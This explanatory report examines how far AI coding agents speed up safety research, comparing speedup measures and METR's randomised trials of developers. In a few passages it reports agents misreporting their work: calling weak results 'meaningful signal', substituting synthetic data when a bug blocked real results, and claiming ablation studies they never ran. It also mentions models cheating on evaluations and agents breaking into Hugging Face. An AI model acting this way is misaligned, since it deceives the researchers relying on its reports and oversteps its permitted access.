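# How Much Current AI Assistance Speeds Up Safety Research: Judging the Evidence

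## Safety research, coding agents and why the speedup matters

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems safe. Researchers train models to behave better, study what happens inside them, and build tests of what they can and will do. Most of this work involves code, and since 2025 researchers have increasingly left the coding to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. The speedup is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output per unit of working time. At a speedup of 1.5x, the same work takes two thirds of the time.

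The size of the speedup matters because some funders, laboratories and researchers now plan around it. They hope AI systems will help with alignment, the problem of making models follow human intentions and values. Fortune (2026) reported this hope, along with a common worry among safety experts that AI may speed up the rest of AI development more than it speeds up alignment.

### Three jobs in safety research

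Some safety research involves training a model to behave differently. For example, researchers try to reduce hallucination, where a language model confidently states something false. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire discussed an early method for doing this. It combines probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others. Whatever the method, someone has to collect examples of the fault, run the training, and check that the fault has become rarer and nothing else has broken.

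Correcting a model is harder when it knows more than whoever is correcting it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods are scored by how much they close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, which is a clearer measure than most safety problems have.

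Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a network. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can recognise, and then test whether their explanations of those features hold on new text. Agents can already attempt both tasks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system with two loops. In one, an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them with targeted prompts. In the other, an agent writes sets of prompts and searches the network's activity for features that distinguish the sets. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, called the field a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some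 computing power.

The third job is building evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. They often start from something that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a later model, describes a new evaluation based on that incident.

Running an evaluation is laborious even when the tasks already exist. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. Staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. They adjust the software around it on a small practice set, then launch about a thousand runs on the real tasks. The runs should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people must check runs in which the model may have cheated. The whole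 process usually takes at least one to two weeks, so an agent that only made the runs faster would save little time.

### What an agent can take over in a small project

Any claim about speedup has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

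Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, modelled the list on O\*NET, the US database that economists use to break occupations into tasks. The list was designed for the work of a frontier AI company as a whole, not for safety teams, but the phases fit safety projects well enough.

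Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of working with the agents of 2025, describes a project on GPT-2, an early language model that can reproduce digits of pi from memory. Goodfire asked its agent, Scribe, to find which neurons store the digits and whether the network stores them more than once. Scribe ran the experiment and reported the results. The description of the phases below uses the standard form of such an experiment.

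People still make the larger choices about which questions are worth researching. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the company's coding agents produced. Agents can help once a project is under way, and Goodfire found their proposals for follow-up experiments surprisingly good.

**Design** means turning the question into a procedure. Here the obvious one is to switch off groups of neurons, see when the recitation fails, and then check whether other groups can produce the recitation on their own. An agent can draft this procedure from a short description, but it can't take into account the ideas the team tried and dropped last month unless somebody wrote them down.

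In the build stage, someone writes the code that loads GPT-2, switches neurons off and scores the output. Coding agents are strongest at this stage, where there was also a lot of time to save. In 2024 interviews, AI researchers told Epoch AI that forming hypotheses was fast and implementing them was slow.

**Running** the experiment mostly means executing the code and fixing whatever crashes, because GPT-2 is small. Goodfire's agent did this in a notebook, a document that keeps the model loaded while the agent fixes and reruns a single step. On large projects, this stage also includes watching training runs for days and keeping clusters of machines working. OpenAI reports that the use of agents to monitor runs rose notably during 2026.

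**Analyse.** If the recitation stops when the agent switches off a certain group of neurons, those neurons may hold the digits, or the damage may have been so broad that the model can no longer produce sensible text of any kind. Telling these apart takes a control experiment and some scepticism, and Goodfire found that its agents weren't sceptical enough. They accepted a perfect score that came from a bug, and they presented weak results as "meaningful signal". Worse, when a bug blocked the real results, an agent might generate synthetic data instead. Research findings usually have no equivalent of the software tests that fail when code is wrong.

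**Communicate.** An agent can write a report in minutes, but someone still has to check it against the code. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of agents that claim to have run ablation studies (experiments that remove a component to see what changes) when the code shows they did not.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, people have little or no part in it. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. A fair guess for the pi project is 4 for building and running, and 1 or 2 for deciding. Analysis is hard to rate because the agent produces a complete analysis, but a person then has to work out whether to believe it. Goodfire says human checking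 is the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents.

### From code completion to agents that work for hours

AI coding tools have changed so quickly that a measured speedup means little without its date. Lau and Guo (2025), in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, examined 90 coding tools and identified three eras. In 2021–2022, the tools completed the line a programmer was typing. In 2023–2024, people asked a chatbot for code and often copied the answer into their own files. In 2024–2025, agents began to replace these earlier tools.

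Anthropic released its Claude Code agent in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its Codex application. According to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, such tools were splitting longer problems among several sub-agents by the end of that year. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* noted that many of the previous year's most sophisticated agents had run as a single conversation, whereas multi-agent systems now worked on their own for hours.

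The tasks agents can handle have also grown longer. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its models could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was about an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Length means the time a skilled person would need, and the agent is often several times faster. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

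A trial from early 2025 therefore describes people working with tools that most researchers have since replaced. Applying its result directly to current tools would be wrong, but so would scaling it up in line with the time horizon. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The newest models still show this gap. According to Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, a November 2026 test tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

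### Today's speedup and the expected one

A funder or team leader has to decide how much human work to buy now. That depends on how much AI speeds up researchers today, which people can measure with difficulty, and how much it will speed them up in a year or two, which they can only forecast.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Evidence about what agents do today can support or undermine the first claim, but the second also depends on whether the trend continues.

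Suppose a safety project needs twelve months of one researcher's time without AI, today's speedup is 1.5x, and the funder expects 3x a year from now. If the researcher starts today and the speedup stays at 1.5x, the work takes eight months. If the funder waits a year and the forecast is right, the work takes four months and costs half as much in salary, but the result arrives in month 16 instead of month 8. If the speedup is still 1.5x after a year, the result arrives in month 20 and the funder has saved nothing. Waiting makes sense only if the forecast is reliable and the result isn't urgent. A team leader who budgets today's project at the expected 3x will run out of money halfway through.

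Safety research may not get the same speedup as the rest of AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. They also say it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. The pi project suggests that the speedup will also vary within safety research. An agent can do much more of the work alone on an evaluation with automatic scoring than on an open question about what a network has learned.

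The kind of human work matters as well as the amount. If agents take over building and running experiments, a funder gets less from paying another person to write code and more from paying people who can choose good questions and catch false results.

### Statistical terms

In a randomised trial, chance decides who works with AI, or which tasks people do with it. Keener people and easier tasks are therefore no more likely than others to end up in the AI group, so a difference between the two groups that is too large to be luck comes from the AI.

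A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. Researchers compute a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. A speedup of 1.2x with an interval from 0.9x to 1.6x is compatible with either a useful gain or a slight slowdown. The interval does not account for flaws in the study's design.

A few people often report enormous gains, which can distort an average. Say five researchers have speedups of 1.1x, 1.2x, 1.3x, 1.4x and 10x. The median, the middle value, is 1.3x. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 3x, which is not close to any of them. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five values multiplied together, is about 1.9x. It suits ratios because if one person works twice as fast with AI and another half as fast, it comes to 1x, while the ordinary mean shows a gain of 25%. A median also doesn't show how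 large the extremes are. In Anthropic's data from Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted agent work lasted about 45 seconds, while by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions and tested whether its models could suggest a better next step than the researcher had taken. Its best model did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone off course, and it says the comparison is not like for like. The model would have had much less room to improve on the researcher's next step at ordinary moments, when that step was sound.

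## Deciding what a claimed speedup measures

A researcher who says that AI has tripled her speed may be thinking of the work she used to do, the work she does now, or how much she gets done overall. These speedups differ because people change what they work on when part of their work starts to take less time. METR explains the differences in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), where "uplift" means speedup.

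The speedup on old tasks covers the tasks a person would do in a typical day if AI were not available. It is the time those tasks take her without AI divided by the time they take with it. The speedup on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks she chooses now that AI is available, including any she still does by hand. The value gain is the value of everything she produces with AI divided by the value of everything she produces without it, if she picks her tasks freely both times. Value here means whatever she or her employer wants more of, such as papers, working evaluations or faults found in a model.

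### An engineer with two kinds of work

In METR's example, an engineer with an eight-hour day writes documents and pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues review before merging. Each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, so now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

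The old day's work took eight hours. With AI it takes six (four for the documents and two for the pull requests), so the speedup on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33, or 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, so the speedup on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, or 50%.

The value gain depends on how the work is valued. METR assumes that value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. This rewards a balance of the two, and eight pull requests with no documents are worth nothing. The old day was worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one is worth √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, which is 41% more. The formula also explains why the engineer splits the day evenly. Three hours on documents and five on pull requests would be worth √(3 × 10) = √30, less than the √32 from four hours on each.

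The measures spread out as AI's effect grows. METR's other case has pull requests that took five hours and now take one.

| | Pull requests 2x faster | Pull requests 5x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per pull request | 1 before, ½ after | 5 before, 1 after |
| A day's work without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| A day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
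| Speedup on old tasks | 8 ÷ (4 + 2) = 1.33x (+33%) | 8 ÷ (4 + 0.8) = 1.67x (+67%) |
| Value gain | √32 ÷ √16 = 1.41x (+41%) | √16 ÷ √3.2 = 2.24x (+124%) |
| Speedup on new tasks | (4 + 8) ÷ 8 = 1.5x (+50%) | (4 + 20) ÷ 8 = 3x (+200%) |

In the second case, the engineer could truthfully report a gain of 67%, 124% or 200% with the same tools on the same day.

### Why the measures normally rise in that order

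In the earlier case where pull requests become twice as fast, the engineer could keep the old mix and do a third more of it, since 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests fit into eight hours with AI. That would be worth 33% more than the old day. The engineer instead chooses four documents and eight pull requests, which are worth 41% more. Because the engineer can always keep the old mix, the value gain is at least as large as the speedup on the old tasks.

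Without AI, the engineer could finish two thirds of the new mix in eight hours, about 2.7 documents and 5.3 pull requests, worth 3.77. But an engineer without AI would choose to produce four of each instead, because that is worth 4. The speedup on new tasks compares the 5.66 produced with AI to 3.77 rather than 4. This understates productivity without AI, so the speedup is 50% when the value gain is 41%.

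Economists have long used the same argument for prices. When some prices fall, a shopper's true gain lies between the saving on the old basket of goods and the saving on the new one, a result METR traces to a 1924 paper by Konüs. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the equivalent result for working time. They assume that people know how much AI speeds up each task, that they divide a fixed amount of time to get the most value, and that doubling every kind of output doubles the value. The last assumption is doubtful for research, because a second evaluation of the same ability usually adds less than the first.

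People also misjudge their speedups. As Kwa recalls, open-source developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Errors like this can reverse the order. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and doesn't speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and moves two hours from documents to pull requests. The engineer now finishes four documents in two hours and six pull requests in six hours. The speedup on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33x, the speedup on new tasks is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25x, and the value gain is √24 ÷ √16 = 1.22x, the lowest of the three.

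METR mentions other reasons why this ordering might not hold. People may spend time on AI today because they expect it to help them later, once they have learned to use it. It is also hard to give people incentives to maximise their output, and there is no agreed way to divide a working day into tasks. So the ordering is a sensible default for experienced users but a poor guide to a team's first month with a new agent.

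### Cadillac tasks

The gap between value and speed is widest for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task" when it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. The image comes from Cunningham's 2026 draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, which compares AI to selling a Cadillac at the price of a Toyota. Someone who buys the Cadillac only because of the lower price hasn't gained the full difference in price, because they would never have paid it.

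A researcher who builds evaluations might work 40 hours a week and spend four of them getting an agent to make an elaborate dashboard for browsing test-run records. Making it by hand would have taken thirty times as long, or 120 hours. Nothing else in her week has become faster, so her speedup on old tasks is 1x, while her speedup on new tasks is (36 + 120) ÷ 40 = 3.9x. METR (2026) does the same calculation for academics who make small websites, in its report on a survey that asked about value and speed separately.

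The dashboard's value depends on how long she would have been willing to spend on it. If she would have built it for six hours of work but not for seven, it is worth about six hours of her ordinary research. It took her four, so she gained the equivalent of two hours in a 40-hour week, or 5% in value. The 3.9x figure also counts the entire drop in the time needed from 120 hours to six, which didn't benefit her because she wouldn't have built the dashboard if it took more than about six hours.

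Cunningham and Whitfill show that if people did almost none of a task before AI and do a lot of it now, the speedup on new tasks can overstate AI's value by any factor. One of them had begun building personal apps with Claude Code once its model could produce a working app from a single request. Apps that would have taken him months now took minutes, but his productivity had changed only modestly. He had built almost no software for himself before, which suggests he hadn't valued it much relative to the work it took.

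Kwa gives examples of extra work that METR's own staff have done with agents, such as drawing diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. If people choose sensibly, an hour spent on these extras with an agent must be worth at least an hour of their core work. Kwa says most METR staff get less than a 25x speedup on the extras, so extras that would take an hour by hand are worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core work, though this lower bound is small.

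Some work that people would not have done without AI is very valuable. A dashboard that exposes a model cheating on its tests may be the most useful thing a safety team makes that month. People also use AI for things they lacked the skill to do at all. A theorist who can't program, for example, may run an experiment for the first time. The experiment may be valuable, but any estimate of how long it would have taken without AI will be enormous or impossible to make. The size of a speedup on new tasks therefore can't distinguish valuable work from work of little value, so someone has to look at what the work led to.

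The shift also affects measurements that seem to hold the tasks fixed. During a later trial, some developers told METR (2026) that they now attempted different kinds of tasks with agents, ones that suited the AI. METR concluded that the trial's time differences might not represent differences in value.

### Mixing old tasks with new ones

Some estimates combine a speedup on individual tasks with the share of working time those tasks take up. These estimates depend heavily on whether that share was measured before or after people began using AI. Cunningham gives the example of a 5x speedup on tasks that fill a tenth of a person's time, assuming the person readily shifts time towards whatever AI makes faster. If the tasks filled a tenth of the time before AI, output rises by 40%. If they fill a tenth of it now, output has risen by only about 9%, because they must have taken up roughly 2% of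 the time before.

A well-known estimate has a related weakness. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. The estimates implied a time saving of about 80%, or a 5x speedup. METR retraces how this speedup translates into a productivity gain for the whole economy. People regularly use Claude for around 11% of the tasks in O\*NET, weighted by wages, and multiplying that share by the natural logarithm of 5 gives a gain of roughly 17%.

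The 11% refers to broad groups of old tasks, while the 5x comes from the particular requests people chose to bring to Claude. A chatbot may well make translating one paragraph into French five times faster without necessarily doing the same for a professional translator's other work, such as rewriting legal documents in another language. METR thinks the 17% is probably too high for this reason. If people have moved far enough towards the easiest requests within each group, they could get a very large speedup on those requests but only a very small gain in value.

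Safety teams could make the same mistake by timing the tasks they hand to agents and applying the result to the whole research programme.

### Measures for a whole organisation

Unlike the engineer's speedup, claims about laboratories concern hundreds of people. In one survey, Anthropic's staff credited its model Claude Mythos Preview with a fourfold productivity gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that nobody outside the company could tell what kind of productivity this was, and defined four possible meanings.

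The serial speedup is the factor X at which a company would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having everyone work X times faster without them. People would do everything faster, including meetings, thinking and writing. Greenblatt also allows picturing this as everyone working X times as many hours without ever tiring.

This is close to the value gain, as METR's engineer shows. Without AI, the engineer would need a day 1.41 times as long, about 11.3 hours, to produce work as valuable as the eight-hour day with AI. The longer day would yield about 5.7 documents and 5.7 pull requests, instead of four and eight. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's site saw this kind of difference as a flaw. The reader argued that people who are merely faster won't write as much code as people with AI, because code still takes them as long relative to other work. That is right about the code,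 but the comparison is between the values of the two days, which can be equal even when the contents differ. A bigger problem is that nobody has worked in the imaginary company, so every answer is a guess.

Greenblatt's earlier definition, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, allows for the company spending as much on running its AI as on salaries. A small safety nonprofit with a tighter budget may get a smaller speedup from the same models.

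The parallel multiplier is the number X for which AI help is worth as much as having X times as many people with similar skills and knowledge but no AI. Having ten times as many people is worth much less than having the same people work ten times faster, because some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join, because someone must find an improvement, build it and test it, usually over several rounds. Interpretability work also takes several rounds when the result of one experiment determines what the next should be. The same AI help therefore has a higher parallel multiplier than serial speedup, so a laboratory that says its agents are worth as much as tripling its staff is claiming less than a 3x serial speedup.

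The speedup on current work is how many times longer the company would take to repeat last week's work without AI. This is the speedup on new tasks, including Cadillacs, for a whole company. Greenblatt thinks this is what people naturally estimate when asked how much AI helps them.

The choice between these measures can matter more than any disagreement about the facts. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that the serial speedup for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic was around 1.6x at the start of April 2026, while the speedup on their current work might have been anywhere from 3x to 20x. Part of the gap came from people moving to tasks that suit AI. Greenblatt added that code written with AI is often sloppier and that people understand it less well, drawbacks that a comparison of hours leaves out. Both figures are one informed person's guesses,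 but METR's examples would lead one to expect a gap of this size.

### Why 90% of the code is not a 10x speedup

Greenblatt's remaining measure is the share of work done by AI, usually the share of code. It is easy to count but hard to interpret. When AI writes 90% of the code, people write only a tenth of it, but for several reasons this doesn't mean they are ten times as productive.

People still spend time on code that AI writes for them, because they have to describe what they want, read the result and send it back when it is wrong. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code, and this work takes half as long as writing that code would have. Coding time then falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 of what it was, a speedup of 1.8x. If coding was half the job and the other half is no faster, the speedup on the whole job is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.275), or about 1.3x. Even if coding took no time, the same job would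 go only twice as fast.

The total amount of code also grows. Imagine a team that used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand and still does, while its agents add 9,000 lines of dashboards and one-off scripts. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the team does its old work no faster.

The share of code written by AI also depends on which code is counted. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, which Amodei then qualified as true of many teams. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that staff merged into shared projects. Counting all useful code, including scripts run only once, would bring the share closer to 90%. Greenblatt guessed that even at 90%, engineers would get a boost of less than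 2x, and less still if staff were using AI heavily just to learn how to use it.

One reader thought this was too low. The reader argued that good organisations review code before merging it, so a boost below about 4x would be surprising if AI wrote 90% of merged code. But review keeps out bad code, not good code that nobody needed much. Greenblatt's count of merged code includes things like web pages for viewing experiment results, which staff would have made less often without AI. And if half of the old job wasn't coding, faster coding alone can't produce a 4x boost on the old tasks.

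The share of code written by AI has risen since. In January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months. By May, Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80%. These shares can't be converted into speedups by dividing all code by the part humans wrote. That would turn 80% into 5x, 99% into 100x, and Cherny's 100% into an infinite speedup.

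### Five questions for any claim

In November 2026 METR published two results that look almost alike. One is from *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people had eight working hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The people METR assigned the model Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

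The other result comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI).

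The 1.8x compares two groups of people who both had AI. The 2x is about the pace of research at a company, AI probably caused only a majority of the increase, and staff were already using AI in the earlier period. Neither shows how much faster a safety researcher works with AI than without it. A few questions bring out such differences:

- Whose work is it? Engineers at a large laboratory, its researchers and an outside safety team do different jobs, often with different models. Greenblatt expected the speedup to vary even between the large companies, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and OpenAI well ahead of Google DeepMind.
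- Which tasks does the figure cover? They may be the tasks people did before AI, the ones they choose now, or a single task that an experimenter picked.
- What is the baseline? It could be no AI at all, last year's model, or an earlier period in which people already used AI.
- Does the figure compare time or value? If it compares time, ask whether people would have done the work without AI, and whether the result is as good.
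- When did someone measure it, and with which tools? The date that counts is when people did the work, which may be many months before publication.

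## Reading the randomised trials of developers

In a randomised trial, the experimenter chooses the baseline and knows which tasks people did and with which tools, which settles several of these questions in advance. METR ran the best-known trial of experienced programmers in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI. The figure is now out of date, but the trial is still worth knowing in detail because its design was unusually careful and the developers believed that AI had sped them up.

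### METR's trial of early 2025

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. After the forecast, a simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI on that task.

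METR's developers defined their tasks before they knew which ones they could use AI for. This order matters because some earlier studies counted pull requests or lines of code, and AI can raise both without any more work getting done, for instance when a developer splits one change into three. In the terms METR introduced later, the trial came close to measuring the speedup on old tasks.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI. Developers recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for. They completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without, most of them in February and March 2025.

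METR compared the times with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one thing while allowing for others:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so β measures a proportional change, and e^β − 1 expresses it as a percentage. A β of about 0.17 gives the 19%. The equation includes the forecast because it predicts much of the variation in how long tasks take. Including it makes the effect of AI easier to detect and corrects for chance differences in difficulty. The plain averages differ by 34%, more than the regression's 19%, because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder.

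The 95% interval runs from 2% longer to 39% longer. A speedup is 1 divided by the new time as a share of the old, so taking 19% longer is a speedup of 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84x, with an interval from 0.72x to 0.98x. This is fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but poor evidence of how much. A more cautious calculation, which also allows for chance in which developers took part, gives a somewhat wider interval.

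### What the developers believed

Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study they thought it had cut it by 20%, a speedup of 1.25x. Their estimate was about one and a half times the measured figure, which was below 1x, meaning that AI had slowed them down. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money to predict the result accurately. Their predictions were less accurate than the developers', averaging 39% and 38% less time respectively.

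The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect. But they were wrong about how AI affected the time a task took.

The screen recordings may help explain this. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said the work took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. People may mistake easier work for faster work, although at least one developer noticed no difference in effort.

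Dividing every later estimate by one and a half would be a mistake, because the gap comes from 16 people using one generation of tools, and anyone who has heard about it may now answer more cautiously. METR suspects this of its own staff, who gave the lowest estimates of any group in its 2026 survey. The more general lesson is that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down on work they know well.

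### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The evidence comes from interviews, recordings and comparisons between small groups of tasks, and the researchers warn against relying heavily on any single piece of it.

Over-optimism helps explain how there could be a slowdown at all. The developers kept using the AI because they thought it was helping. They were free to ignore it, so if they had noticed it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, and the average loss of time would have been close to zero.

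They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves close to expert and on tasks they could do without looking much up. AI seemed more useful for unfamiliar work. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when someone saves a change) for the first time thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI, although the trial gives reason to doubt such estimates.

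A related cause is that much of the developers' knowledge wasn't written down. A developer might know that an odd line has to stay because old data depend on it, though nothing in the code explains why. It is hard to put years of such knowledge into a prompt.

The projects were also large and, on average, ten years old. Developers reported that the AI did worse in these conditions. It sometimes changed unrelated parts of a file, and developers had to find and undo those changes.

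The last cause is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time on the tasks where they could use AI. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI on a problem, then threw the result away and solved the problem by hand.

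Reliability has probably changed most since then. Even in 2025, METR's early tests suggested that an agent working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a task on some of these projects, though it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A developer's familiarity with a project doesn't depend on the model, so it could still limit the gain for similar developers today. Someone starting a new project or working on an unfamiliar one lacks that advantage, and Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with a substantial speedup in those cases. Research code can be familiar or new to the person working on it, which is one reason to look at safety teams' own data.

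### Objections to the result

Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had saw a similar slowdown, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Long practice might still help, but only two developers had more than 50 hours of experience, which is too few to settle the question. One seemed to be roughly 25% faster with AI. The other, who later told METR that they had misreported their experience and in fact had over 100 hours, was slower with AI, and including them brings the estimated speedup for the experienced group to about zero.

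Several other objections concern the measurements, and METR could check most of these:

- Cursor may have been an unfamiliar place to work. But developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task took 24% longer with AI.
- People may misreport their hours. On the tasks with usable recordings, the length of the recordings implies a slowdown of 25%, and the developers' own reports imply 24%.
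- Some people may have broken the rules. METR found AI in 3 of the 54 recordings it checked of tasks where the developer wasn't supposed to use it.
- Developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time, but chance could explain the difference, and longer code isn't necessarily more work. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks also had a smaller slowdown than the rest, when this objection predicts a larger one.

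METR paid developers the same hourly rate for tasks with and without AI. Hourly pay might reward slow work, but it could explain the result only if it made developers dawdle more when they had AI.

METR couldn't rule out that developers, who chose the order of their tasks, did the ones without AI when they were freshest. It also couldn't rule out that heavy users of AI declined to join because they would have had to give it up for half their tasks. Nobody gave METR this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it would probably keep them out of a future study.

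*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates how far the result extends beyond these 16 people. It treats the trial as one of many that researchers could have run with different people and projects. One trial can't show how much such trials would differ, so the reanalysis bases that variation on collections of medical and economic trials. The estimate for METR's own developers barely changes. For developers more widely, the estimated probability that AI of that period slowed them down is between 66% and 79%. In one version of the model, the range for the average effect is from 55% less time to 193% more, or a speedup factor of about 2.2x to 0.34x.

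That range is so wide mainly because the model assumes that trials of AI tools vary as much as trials of medicines, and nobody knows whether they do. But even in spring 2025, 0.84x would have been a weak guess for a different team working on different code.

### The trial that began in August 2025

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with a similar design and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for not trusting them. The trial covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

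| | Change in time with AI | Approximate speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Early 2025, developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Early 2025, measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

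Both late-2025 results are consistent with AI having no effect on speed (1x). The rise from 0.84x to 1.22x may not be due only to better tools, because the second figure leaves out six of the original 16 developers, who may have differed from those who returned. The gap between returning and new developers is also small enough to be chance. A real gap would be puzzling, because the new developers included people on smaller and younger projects, where the first trial's explanations for its slowdown would predict more help from AI.

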